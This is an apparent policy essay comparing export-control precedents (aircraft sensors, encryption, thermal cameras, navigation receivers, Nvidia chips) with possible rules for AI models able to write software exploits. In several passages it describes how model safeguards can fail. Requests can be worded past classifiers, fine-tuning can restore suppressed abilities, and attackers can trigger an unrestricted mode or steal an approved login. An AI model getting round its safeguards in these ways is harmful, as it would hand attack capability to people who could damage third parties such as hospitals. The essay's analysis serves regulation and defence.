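The government had largely adopted Boeing's view of the chip two years before the settlement. In January 2004, the State Department allowed such sensors to come off its list when they were built into standby instruments for civil aircraft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004) then moved one version of the chip to the EAR, but only when it was inside such an instrument or being shipped for installation in one. Exporting a chip to a foreign instrument maker required a license for every country except Canada. Once the chip was installed, the instrument and the aircraft came under much lighter anti-terrorism controls. All other QRS-11 chips stayed under the ITAR, as did the technology for making them.

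The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still set no de minimis level for the QRS11 chip, so a foreign-made aircraft with the chip in its standby instrument remained subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), however small the American share. After inquiries from industry, BIS's *Expanded Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2007) extended the arrangement to primary instruments and automatic flight controls, again with no minimum. The current de minimis rule no longer mentions the chip.

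The exception made sense because a chip inside an airliner is hard to put to another use, and each jet contains only a few. Weights inside payroll software are different if the customer receives a copy, because anyone who can find the file can duplicate it at almost no cost. Remote use is closer to the case of the cockpit instrument, because the customer gets answers without ever holding the weights. However, the customer can still ask the model for an exploit unless something blocks it.

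Aircraft makers could also comply with the original rule because they had parts lists, could apply for licenses, and could replace the chip, as Sikorsky did according to The Herald's *Chips are down* (2005). A payroll company with a controlled model could apply for a license or change suppliers, but it couldn't replace the part of the model that writes exploits.

### Control through the tools of production

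A foreign product with no American content can still be subject to the EAR under the direct product rules. These rules apply to products made directly from specified American technology or software, and to products from a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology. For example, a chip made in Asia might contain nothing American but be made on machines built from American designs. Depending on the rule, the product's type, destination or buyer must also meet the listed conditions.

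Under the de minimis rule, American technology and source code used to design or produce foreign goods or software don't count as incorporated in them, so they add nothing to the percentage of controlled content. A direct product rule can still subject the finished product to US controls because it was made using that technology or source code.

In August 2026, the regulations still included a direct product rule for model weights, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule that introduced it. The direct product rule covers listed weights produced abroad using controlled computing equipment. A note extends it to weights modified by fine-tuning or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save space. Because the rule depends on how the model was produced, testing the model's capabilities wouldn't show whether it applies.

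### Four possible shares

A de minimis rule for dangerous capabilities would need a percentage threshold, most obviously a share of training data, tasks, revenue or outputs. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the difficulty.

| Measure | Dangerous part | Whole | Share | How a developer could halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 billion words about exploits | 10 trillion words | 0.05% | Add 10 trillion words on other subjects |
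| Tasks | 1 exploit-writing task | 1,000 tasks tested | 0.1% | Test 1,000 more office tasks |
| Revenue | $50 million from security customers | $10 billion | 0.5% | Double sales to everyone else |
| Outputs | 200 working exploits a day | 2 billion answers a day | 0.00001% | Double the number of ordinary answers |

All four shares are far below 10%, and nothing in the last column would make the model worse at writing exploits.

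Training data is a poor measure of controlled content because a model can learn to write exploits from material that isn't about exploits, as Mythos Preview seems to have done. An auditor who counted documents about hacking might find very few and approve the model. If the auditor counted all code as dangerous, Mythos Preview would exceed the threshold, but so would every coding assistant.

The share of tasks depends on how the tester divides up the work, and nothing about the model determines the right number of tasks. "Payroll" could be one task, or fifty if every tax form counts separately.

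A revenue threshold can control a weak tool and exempt a much stronger model. A small company that sells only a weak scanning tool to hospitals would get 100% of its revenue from security, while security would account for 0.5% of the revenue from a much stronger general-purpose model. Criminals using free or stolen accounts might not add anything to the security revenue.

The share of outputs that are dangerous can fall while the damage stays the same, which makes it a poor measure even though it counts what the model actually produces. Suppose one in every hundred of the 200 daily exploits leads to an attack that does $5 million in damage. That makes two attacks and $10 million in damage a day. If ordinary use doubles, the share of dangerous outputs falls by half, but the damage is still $10 million. A popular model would therefore look safer than an obscure one with the same weights. The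 outputs are also hard to count, because only whoever runs the service can do it, and nobody can once a developer publishes the weights.

A percentage threshold works better for sensors than for exploits produced by an AI model. Each sensor has a price, and a machine with twice as many sensors has about twice the controlled content. One exploit can work on every computer that has the same flaw, and copying it costs nothing. The expected harm depends on how many attacks succeed and how bad they are, not on how many harmless answers the model gives.

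### What a model adds to existing tools

A marginal-capability threshold would be more useful. It compares how well people can do a dangerous task with the model and how well they can do it with what they already have:

added capability = success rate with the model − success rate with the best existing tools

If testers turn 30% of a fixed set of software flaws into working exploits using existing tools and 55% using the new model, the model adds 25 percentage points. A rule could control any model that adds more than 10 points. This measure excludes harmless uses such as payroll and translation, so a developer can't lower the result by selling the model to more customers for those uses.

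Researchers can already make this kind of comparison for cyberattacks. In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, having a proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate on 27 flaws by about 41 percentage points. A new model may therefore add little if attackers already have a proof of concept for every flaw, but it could add a lot if they have to start from the code alone.

A regulator would need to choose which users to test as well as which tools. A model might help a student a great deal and an experienced attacker hardly at all, or it might help only the attacker if it takes an expert to tell which of its answers are wrong. Averaging the two groups' results could hide a large effect on one of them, so it is better to test them separately, even though this costs more.

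The number of testers also matters, especially if success is rare. Suppose 10% of people succeed with existing tools and 20% with the model. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the rates are 1% and 2%, it needs about 2,300 per group. A trial large enough to detect such small differences might be practical for software tasks, which automated agents can repeat cheaply. It would be much harder for laboratory work, and nobody could ethically let participants carry out a real biological attack.

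As in the AI version of the "specially designed" test, a low score would count only if testers had switched off the safeguards and tried hard to elicit the ability. Even then, the success rate may not reflect a drop in cost. Suppose a specialist can write an exploit in 40 hours at $100 an hour, and a model with the same success rate can do it for $40. The formula gives an added capability of zero, but an attacker with $4,000 can pay for a hundred exploits instead of one. The threshold should therefore include the cost and time per success.

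The most serious problem is that existing tools keep improving. Suppose the limit is 10 points above the best available model, which succeeds on 20% of tasks, and five new models come out, each scoring 8 points higher than the last. No single release crosses the limit, but together they triple the success rate to 60%. A regulator could instead compare every model with the best one available on a fixed date, which would put the second release over the limit, at 16 points above the baseline. After a few years, though, that rule would restrict models that add nothing to what an attacker can download for free.

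The best compromise is probably a marginal threshold with an absolute limit above it. The marginal threshold would exempt models that add little to the danger from existing models. The absolute limit would require officials to review any very dangerous model, even if a rival had just released something similar, and decide whether restricting it would still do any good. They would have to base that limit on evidence about harm, which a test score alone can't provide.

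Here too, the developer would have to run the tests and pass on the results, or a government laboratory with full access could run them. The payroll company could then rely on the results much as a factory relies on a supplier's classification of a sensor.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Companies rarely use a model unchanged. They fine-tune it for their own work, or distill it by training a smaller "student" model on the answers of the larger "teacher". Regulators need a rule for deciding whether the resulting model is still controlled.

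A see-through rule for models would treat anything built from controlled weights as controlled. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came close to this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the bill's "covered model derivatives" included plain copies, lightly fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. Payroll software with a covered model inside could therefore have been covered, like a jet with a QRS-11 chip. Controlling the software would be reasonable if the customer could extract the weights, but excessive if the product only returned payroll calculations from a remote server.

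The amount of fine-tuning isn't a good guide either. Pistillo and Villalobos found that general performance rose by about 2% once fine-tuning used 14.4% of the original training compute, and they proposed counting fine-tuning toward training-compute thresholds when it exceeds 15%. They note that fine-tuning can have a larger effect on narrow tasks. In the unlearning experiment described earlier, just 25 steps of fine-tuning restored most of a model's lost performance on hazardous biology questions. A threshold based on general performance would miss fine-tuning this small, even when it restores a dangerous capability.

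Distillation escapes a content test almost entirely. The student model doesn't have to contain any of the teacher's weights, and the de minimis rule ignores technology used only in production, so the student's controlled content could be 0%. Yet it may have learned the dangerous skill. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold reduction in the computing needed when developers reuse models in this way, so the student can also take much less computing to train than its abilities suggest. A direct product rule could cover the student because its training answers came from the teacher, but it would also cover a student that had learned only a harmless skill, such as sorting invoices.

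It would be better to presume that a fine-tuned or distilled model is controlled if its parent was, and let its maker rebut this by testing the new model. The maker knows what the model was trained to do and, unlike an ordinary customer, either has the weights or can ask whoever trained the model for it to run the tests. A distilled model that sorts invoices, for example, could be exempt if it scores poorly on tests of the dangerous ability even after testers try to retrain it. The tests should be more demanding for a fine-tuned copy of a strong model, because the copy starts with the parent's weights and may keep the dangerous ability even after it stops showing up in ordinary use.

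## Encryption: a controlled function found in almost every product

Encryption is the closest precedent in export law for a sensitive ability found in nearly every product. The payroll company's software, for example, encrypts salary files before sending them to banks, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996, American law classed strong commercial encryption as a munition. Today the company can probably ship its software to most countries without a license or a report, although the encryption is far stronger than anything it could easily have exported then.

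### From munition to ordinary software

Officials judged encryption largely by the length of its key in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, every 56-bit key in 2.3 years and every 64-bit key in 585 years. In the early 1990s, companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but longer keys usually required the State Department's permission.

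In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the EAR. A memorandum from the White House (1996) warned that criminal organizations could use encryption to threaten Americans, but it also cited the spread of civilian uses and the importance of the market to the economy. The move freed little by itself. Under the White House order, officials didn't have to grant a license or drop a control just because foreigners sold a comparable product. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the transfer into effect. (BIS used that name until 2002.)

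The administration also wanted a way to keep reading messages. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that police can obtain with legal authority. Under an earlier proposal, the Clipper chip of 1993, government agencies would have held the spare keys, an arrangement called key escrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that key recovery would set up worldwide government surveillance without privacy safeguards.

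Customers abroad could buy encryption from non-American suppliers. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) described the industry's complaint that American companies couldn't export even relatively weak encryption that foreign suppliers readily sold. William Reinsch ran export administration at the Commerce Department in those years. His 2026 CSIS column, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, lists encryption among the technologies where strict American controls pushed buyers toward alternatives and other countries toward developing them.

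Daniel Bernstein, a professor who had written an encryption program, sued for the right to distribute its source code without a license. In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for him. Judge Fletcher wrote that the EAR required scientists to get a license before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards, which together violated the First Amendment. Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the ruling that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would relax the controls.

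The litigation probably explains why the new rules were so lenient on published source code. Competition better explains why the government also freed ordinary compiled products, since Bernstein's case wasn't about those.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any key length to non-government customers in almost every country, and retail products to governments as well. The U.S. government still conducted a technical review of most products before sale, required reports after sale, and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. It has since dropped much of the pre-sale review and reporting for consumer products.

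### A messaging app, step by step

Suppose a company in Chicago sells a messaging app for $3 and wants to sell it in Brazil. The app encrypts messages with a standard, published method and a 256-bit key.

**Has the company published it?** If the app were a free download, it would no longer be subject to the EAR once the company had classified it. Posting the source code would have the same effect. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, the company would have to notify the government of the posting only if the code used "non-standard cryptography", roughly a method that no recognized standards body has adopted. Building the app from someone else's open-source code wouldn't exempt it, according to the bureau's *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, because the result is a new product that needs its own evaluation. The app costs $3, so the company has to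 continue to the next question.

The main encryption entry, ECCN 5A002, and its software counterpart, 5D002, cover encryption that uses keys longer than 56 bits to keep data confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that checking a password, signing a document or preventing piracy doesn't count. This app's encryption is covered because it hides the content of messages.

**What is the product mainly for?** The entry covers products whose primary function is information security, communications and networking, or computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *5A002 a.1-a.5* describes the primary function as the product's "obvious or main purpose", and gives examples on both sides of the line:

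- A vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda falls outside the entry, because its purpose is to sell drinks.
- An app that lets a garage and a customer discuss a car repair falls outside, but a general chat app falls inside.
- A child's laptop that connects only to one reading site falls outside, but a general-purpose laptop falls inside.

The payroll software falls outside the control for the same reason as the vending machine. The messaging app exists to communicate, so it remains controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the exclusion as a separate note in 2010. The *Commerce Control List* (2012) also required that products' encryption be "limited to supporting their primary function" and that the exporter give officials the technical details on request. BIS later rewrote the note as part of the entry.

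To decide whether a product is mass-market, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers how many copies the company sells, the price, the sales channels, the typical customer and how much skill the product requires, according to its *Mass market (Section 740.17)*. A $3 app in a public app store qualifies easily. The company moves it to a less restrictive entry, 5D992.c, which carries only anti-terrorism controls, and can then sell it in Brazil without a license.

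Until 2021, the company would also have had to list the app in an annual report. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended that requirement for most finished consumer products in its *Export Administration Regulations* (2021). BIS calculated that 75% of encryption reports concerned only mass-market products and that 80% of those products used standard methods, so the number of reports would fall by 60%. It also expected 80% fewer notices about published source code.

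A product that doesn't qualify as mass-market needs License Exception ENC, a standing permission to export encryption on conditions that depend on the product and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the conditions. Buyers in a group of mostly allied countries, called the "allied list" here, get easier treatment. Leaving aside heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran, the conditions would affect different versions of the messaging product as follows.

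| Version | Before export | Reports afterwards | Sales that still need a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $3 app | The company classifies it | None | None |
| An edition sold to a few firms on negotiated contracts | The company classifies it | Annual, listing each product once | None |
| The app with the company's own unpublished encryption method | Classification request to BIS, with a 30-day wait outside the allied list | None | None |
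| Server software for encrypted calls among more than 2,500 devices | The same request and wait | Sales reports twice a year | "More sensitive" government users outside the allied list |
| An edition customized for a government | The same request and wait | Sales reports twice a year | All government users outside the allied list |

A classification request includes answers to a technical questionnaire. BIS reviews it together with a coordinator at Fort Meade, the headquarters of the National Security Agency, which has codebreakers who can judge it. If BIS hasn't objected after 30 days, the company can start exporting, although BIS can pause the 30-day period if it needs more information. Patches, name changes and most upgrades don't require another request, but a change to the encryption method does.

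The same exception covers some hacking tools that use encryption. For "network penetration tools", it has the same bar on knowing misuse as the ACE exception, and a company also needs a license to sell them to governments outside the allied list. These tools therefore face much tighter rules than the chat app, even when they encrypt data the same way.

### Functions that stay locked

Some companies ship a product with its encryption switched off and sell the key that turns it on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls this "cryptographic activation". BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* defines the mechanism as one that the manufacturer builds and that works for only one copy of the product or one customer, such as a license key tied to a serial number.

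Suppose the Chicago company ships its server software with all the encryption locked. The software falls outside the main encryption entry until a customer enters the key. The rules also cover the key itself, because it supplies the controlled function. A key that unlocks the server software in the table comes under the same restrictions as that software. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by shipping a locked product and sending the key later.

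The lock has to be secure. If a customer could turn on the encryption by editing a settings file, the software would fall under the entry from the start.

A similar rule could work for AI models that customers use remotely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so the rule could treat Fable as the locked product and require a license for the permission that unlocks it. Anthropic could comply because it runs the model and manages the accounts.

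But it would be hard to say when such a lock is secure. Encryption software can block a piece of code until it has checked a digital signature, while Fable's classifiers have to assess each request, and a clever user may word a request for an exploit so that it gets through. If one success in a thousand attempts means the ability is usable without the key, few models would count as locked. A regulator would have to set an acceptable failure rate and decide how hard testers should try. For models with published weights, a lock that users can remove by fine-tuning should not count.

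### Export-grade encryption and the attacks of 2015

In the 1990s, many companies made a strong version of their software for Americans and a weak "export-grade" version for everyone else. Netscape's browser, for example, came with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. Export-grade products also used short numbers, typically 512 bits, for the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. (These numbers have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection, because there are faster ways to attack them than trying every possibility.)

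American websites had to work with foreign browsers, so the protocol for secure web connections included both strong encryption methods and weak, export-grade ones. The browser and the website chose one at the start of each connection. After January 2000, American companies had little reason to keep the weak methods, but many websites continued to accept them.

In March 2015, researchers in Europe and at Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK, which used those leftovers against people with modern browsers:

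1. An attacker on the same network, such as a café's Wi-Fi, intercepts the browser's request for a strong connection and changes it to a request for an export-grade one.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit key.
3. A bug in the browser makes it accept the short key, although it never asked for one.
4. The attacker breaks the key with about $100 of rented computing and can then read or alter the traffic.

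Versions of Safari, Internet Explorer and Android's browser had the bug. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted still accepted the export-grade method. Many of these sites used the same short key for long periods, so an attacker who broke it once could attack many visitors.

Logjam, which another team disclosed that May, used a different export-grade method and exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a bug in the browser. The protocol gave the browser no reliable way to tell that someone had changed its request. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable, and most of those relied on the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

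The researchers demonstrated these attacks themselves, so the results show that users were vulnerable but not how many were attacked. Even so, the export rules had clearly left an unintended risk. The weak encryption methods were meant for foreigners in the 1990s, but fifteen years later they endangered Americans with up-to-date browsers.

Weak encryption exposes the people who rely on it, whereas a model that is bad at writing exploits doesn't expose anyone, though it might if the developer's changes also made it worse at finding flaws in its customers' code. The closer parallel is a product with two modes and a switch between them that an outsider can operate. In a model like Fable, the dangerous mode is the unrestricted one. If a developer builds a way to turn off the classifiers for approved customers, an attacker may learn to trigger it or steal an approved customer's login. The developer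 also has to close old routes, including test accounts and earlier versions, once it no longer needs them.

### What a rule for AI models could borrow

The encryption rules assign the paperwork well. A reseller can rely on the producer's own classification for the least sensitive products and on BIS's ruling for the others. A foreign company that builds classified American encryption into its product doesn't need a new classification if it doesn't change the encryption. A rule for AI could likewise let the payroll company rely on the model developer's classification and require it to act only if it changed the model.

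Changes that matter are harder to identify in a model than in encryption software. A programmer can tell whether an update touches the encryption method, but a payroll company that fine-tunes a model on tax forms can't easily tell whether it has also weakened the model's refusals or restored an ability that the developer had suppressed. The company would need the developer to supply a test that it could run after each round of training.

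Graduated review could also carry over to AI models. Developers of ordinary models could classify them and report once a year, while developers of models above some threshold would apply to the government first. The 30-day default would be risky for these stronger models, because if officials miss a problem and the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Missing a problem in a messaging app does less harm, since customers can get encryption elsewhere. Developers should therefore have to wait for the government's answer before publishing the weights of a model above the threshold.

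Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the government already has a body that could do such reviews, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models before release under agreements with the major developers. Hoefer says there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. Encryption exporters have had one for years, so the Chicago company can look up the effect of adding a 2,501st device to its server.

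The primary-function exclusion is more dangerous to copy. A rule that covered only models whose main purpose is hacking would exempt nearly every general-purpose model, including Mythos, because people use these models mainly for other work. BIS avoided this problem with laptops by listing general-purpose computing as a function that brings a product under the entry. An AI rule could list general-purpose models in the same way, but it would then cover weak models as well as strong ones and would still need a test of what each can do.

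The exclusion makes more sense for products built on models. A payroll assistant that can only look up deductions and explain payslips resembles the laptop that connects only to a reading site, while the coding assistant that the payroll company's engineers use is more like the general-purpose laptop. It would be worth keeping the old condition that encryption had to be limited to supporting the product's main purpose. The company would then have to show that users can't get the payroll assistant to write exploits, not just that it sells the product for payroll.

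Mass-market treatment would be even worse. It loosens controls on products that are cheap, widely sold and easy to use, which makes sense if the government mainly wants to stop foreign agencies from getting specialized equipment. But those qualities would make an exploit-writing model more dangerous, because more people could use it for attacks and they would need less skill.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

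Encryption mainly protects the people who use it. If a million people install the messaging app, strangers usually can't read their messages. Some criminals will use it to hide their plans, as the White House feared in 1996, but they still need other means to commit the crime. An exploit, however, is a means of committing the crime, and a hospital can lose its records to an attacker who used a model that the hospital never bought and had no say in licensing.

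Wide release of an encrypted messaging app better protected each new user and the people they wrote to. Wide release of a model that can write exploits may not bring the same benefit. A strong coding model also helps defenders find and fix flaws before anyone attacks, but they have to install each fix on every vulnerable machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that they missed. Releasing such a model to defenders first could therefore be reasonable, even though delaying encryption in a similar way would mostly have left people unprotected.

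Competition may also take longer to undermine controls on models than it did controls on encryption. A skilled programmer abroad could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so American controls withheld little. Training a leading model also requires a very large number of specialized chips. But once someone else trains a comparable model, a control that made sense at first could hurt American developers without stopping any attacker.

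Hoefer distinguishes a rule that covers any sensitive capability from one that covers only what a model adds to existing tools, and notes that the first is much easier to administer. Encryption policy moved some way from the broader rule toward the narrower one as strong products became common. The argument for the broader rule is stronger for AI, since officials who wait for proof that a capability is new may act too late. But for encryption, even the broader rule could be based on key length, which an exporter can easily find in the product's specifications and which is the same for every user. How well a model writes exploits depends on who is asking, which tools they connect to it and how many times they let it try.

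## Selling a limited version: cameras, navigation receivers and chips

A company can sometimes keep a product outside an export control by lowering or locking the property that the control measures, as software makers did with 40-bit encryption keys. Makers of thermal cameras, satellite-navigation receivers and AI chips have done the same, with very different results.

### Cameras held to nine frames a second

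A thermal camera forms an image from heat, so it works in the dark. An electrician can use one to find an overheating cable, and an army can use one to aim a weapon. Aiming at a moving target requires a high frame rate, because a faster camera captures more of the target's path, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to License Requirements and License Exception Eligibility* (2009) explains. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3.3 metres between images at 9 frames a second (9 Hz), but half a metre at 60 Hz. The electrician can use the slower camera because the cable doesn't move.

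eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* excludes cameras with a maximum frame rate of 9 Hz or less from its main entry for uncooled thermal cameras, the common type. These slower cameras fall under another entry that carries only anti-terrorism controls. Faster cameras can need a license for every country except Canada, depending on their frame rate and number of sensor elements. Many manufacturers therefore offer the same model with "fast video" or "slow video", according to U.S. Department of Energy guidance.

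Since 2009, exporters have needed a license under the control list for software that lifts the 9 Hz frame-rate limit, because a buyer could otherwise import a slow camera freely and speed it up with a download. The 9 Hz exclusion itself doesn't require the maker to enforce the limit in any particular way, or expressly require that the user be unable to undo it.

Other entries make tamper resistance a condition of the exclusion itself:

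- A camera built into a passenger car can escape the main entry at any frame rate, but only if an active mechanism stops it from working once someone removes it from the car.
- One exclusion for another kind of camera requires a sensor that becomes permanently inoperable when someone takes it out.
- For underwater microphone arrays, "able to be modified" has a physical definition, which includes having more than 10% spare wiring. An inspector can count wires without asking what the owner plans to do.

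These conditions address the risk that users will remove a limit set in software. In 2013, hobbyists found that the E4, a cheap camera from the American maker Flir, had the same sensor as a more expensive model. They raised the E4's resolution from 80 × 60 to 320 × 240 pixels by changing a configuration file. Flir had set that limit for commercial reasons, but a frame-rate limit stored in the same way would be just as easy to remove.

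A slow camera can still be useful to an army. The camera maker ICI tells customers that it can ship a 9 Hz camera with a 640 × 480 sensor to most countries. That sensor has 307,200 elements, nearly three times the threshold that places a faster camera in the strictest group. For watching a border at night, the extra detail probably matters more than the frame rate.

The government therefore added an end-use control that requires exporters to get a license before sending even a 9 Hz camera to a military user. The Bureau of Industry and Security lifted this requirement for some of the closest US allies in 2024. Flir's *Export Compliance Information for Purchasers* passes the restriction on to buyers. The maker can build the 9 Hz limit into the camera, but only the seller can find out whether the customer is a military user, and neither can do much about resale.

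### Receivers that stop giving a position

The best-known limits on satellite-navigation receivers are out of date. The old munitions-list entry covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres per second) or more. Hobbyists still call these the "COCOM limits", after the Cold War committee. The current entry in the EAR, 7A105, has no altitude threshold and covers receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can provide navigation information at more than 600 metres per second.

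*U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022) traces the 600 figure to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls on missile technology. Receivers designed for missiles are controlled at any speed, while ordinary commercial receivers usually face only light controls.

Makers have usually enforced such limits in firmware, the software built into the device. The receiver can still calculate its position and speed when it is moving too fast, but the firmware withholds the result. The old entry required both high altitude and high speed, but some makers cut off the output when a receiver passed just one limit. People who flew research balloons, which drift slowly above 18 km, could therefore lose track of them for no security reason.

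The speed limit suits ballistic missiles because their range depends on their speed. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, the greatest range of a projectile is:

range = speed² ÷ gravitational acceleration

A projectile launched at 600 metres per second has a range of about 37 km. To reach 300 km, the range at which many missile controls begin, it needs a speed of about 1,700 metres per second. A missile designer therefore can't reach that range without exceeding the receiver's speed limit, but a drone can fly there slowly over several hours, so an ordinary receiver can guide it the whole way.

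The limit also does little to stop a skilled engineer, who can write receiver software for a programmable radio without the limit. It mainly affects buyers who need a finished product, and there may not be many of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected 12 license applications a year when it corrected two receiver entries because an earlier rule had missed items leaving the munitions list (*Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items*, 2018).

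### Nvidia's reduced chips for China

In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The new entry, 3A090, set two limits, and a chip came under it only if it reached both:

- **Processing performance of 4,800.** This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992.
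- **A link speed of 600 gigabytes per second.** This is how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

Nvidia responded by lowering only the link speed.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
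| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Reached both 2022 limits |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Below the 2022 link limit |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Below the 2023 limits |

The entry also covered chips that a user could program to reach the limits. Nvidia said nobody could do this with the A800, so the limit was measurable and hard to reverse. But the limit didn't prevent what the government was worried about. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, after its engineers arranged the work so that the chips spent less time waiting for data from one another.

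In October 2023, BIS kept processing performance in the test but replaced link speed with performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The change was meant to stop makers from avoiding the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. The controls now covered chips with a performance of at least 4,800, at least 2,400 if their density was at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

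The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at training but read data from its memory faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. This helps when a model writes long answers, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for each new piece of text. The 2023 test did not measure memory speed or link speed.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular export limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day. The government did not stop sales of Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, when it told the company directly that it needed a license for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed. The Trump administration reversed the halt three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

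The US government then moved away from reduced chips, and in January 2026 it began reviewing applications to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip that Nvidia hadn't cut down for the Chinese market. The US approved ten Chinese buyers, but China's government restricted imports. In July, a US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

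In November, Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia didn't explain the halt or say whether it would be permanent.

Selling the full chip under license makes compliance harder to check than selling a reduced chip did. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a summary from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that the H200 license requirements are hard to audit once the chips are in China. The H20's performance is limited wherever it goes, so nobody has to check whether the buyer kept a promise about it. But a performance limit doesn't stop a buyer from smuggling full-strength chips or renting them abroad.

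### When a limited version works

A limited version is useful if an outsider can measure the limited property, the buyer can't easily undo the limit, and a product just below the threshold is much less dangerous than the full product. Nvidia's chips met the first two conditions but not the third, because the threshold didn't reflect how useful the chips were to AI developers.

Companies will normally design to the threshold, since the most valuable product they can sell without a license is usually just below it. Camera makers do this too, but it causes little concern because a 9 Hz camera is bad at following a fast target. Designing to the threshold defeats a control when the maker can compensate with something the rule doesn't measure. Nvidia could sell the A800 with full processing performance because the rule covered only chips that reached the limits for both processing performance and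 data transfer speed. If reaching either limit had been enough, Nvidia would have had to reduce both.

Revising the metric is slow and expensive. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 to China for months before the 2023 revision, and it took a $4.5 billion charge after the 2025 halt left it with H20s it couldn't sell. A company that follows the published limits can reasonably complain when officials change them, but a promise never to change them would help designers find the gaps. A review zone below the threshold could help, because a company whose chip came close would have to show officials the design before selling it.

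### A limited edition of an AI model

A developer could sell a coding model in two editions, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A rule could let anyone buy the limited edition if it can turn no more than 10% of a test set of software flaws into working exploits. The payroll company would buy the limited edition, and approved security firms would buy the full one.

The limit is much easier to undo if the payroll company downloads the weights, because someone can then fine-tune them. The law could copy the camera rule and control the means of undoing the limit, such as training data made to restore the ability. But frame-rate software has to fit a particular camera, while published exploits could serve as training data for almost any model. Weights also have no proven equivalent of a sensor that stops working when removed.

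The control list's rule for add-ons is a better guide. Officials judge certain modular high-speed cameras by their maximum capability with the available plug-ins, according to the manufacturer's specifications. Testers could likewise judge a model with the best security tools and agent programs that customers can attach. A camera maker knows which plug-ins fit, but any programmer can write a new tool for a model after the test. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test as tools improved, and could withdraw or change the limited edition only if it had kept the weights to itself.

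It is also hard to set a threshold that matches the danger. If the threshold is 10% and the test set represents 1,000 real flaws, a model that scores 9% writes 90 working exploits and a model that scores 11% writes 110. Only the second would need a license, although an attacker could do serious damage with either. Physics can justify a cutoff for missile range, but nothing similar makes the danger from exploits drop sharply below 10%.

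### Why a benchmark score is weaker than a frame rate

A technician can count a camera's frames and get the same answer as the maker, but a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare models) depends on the tester as well as the model.

In the experiment by Saebo and colleagues, adding a proof of concept to the prompt raised one model's success rate from 56% to 96%. The same weights would therefore have fallen below a 75% regulatory threshold without the proof of concept and above it with one.

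A tester who leaves out a common tool, such as an agent program that lets the model run its code and try again, measures a weaker product than the one customers will have.

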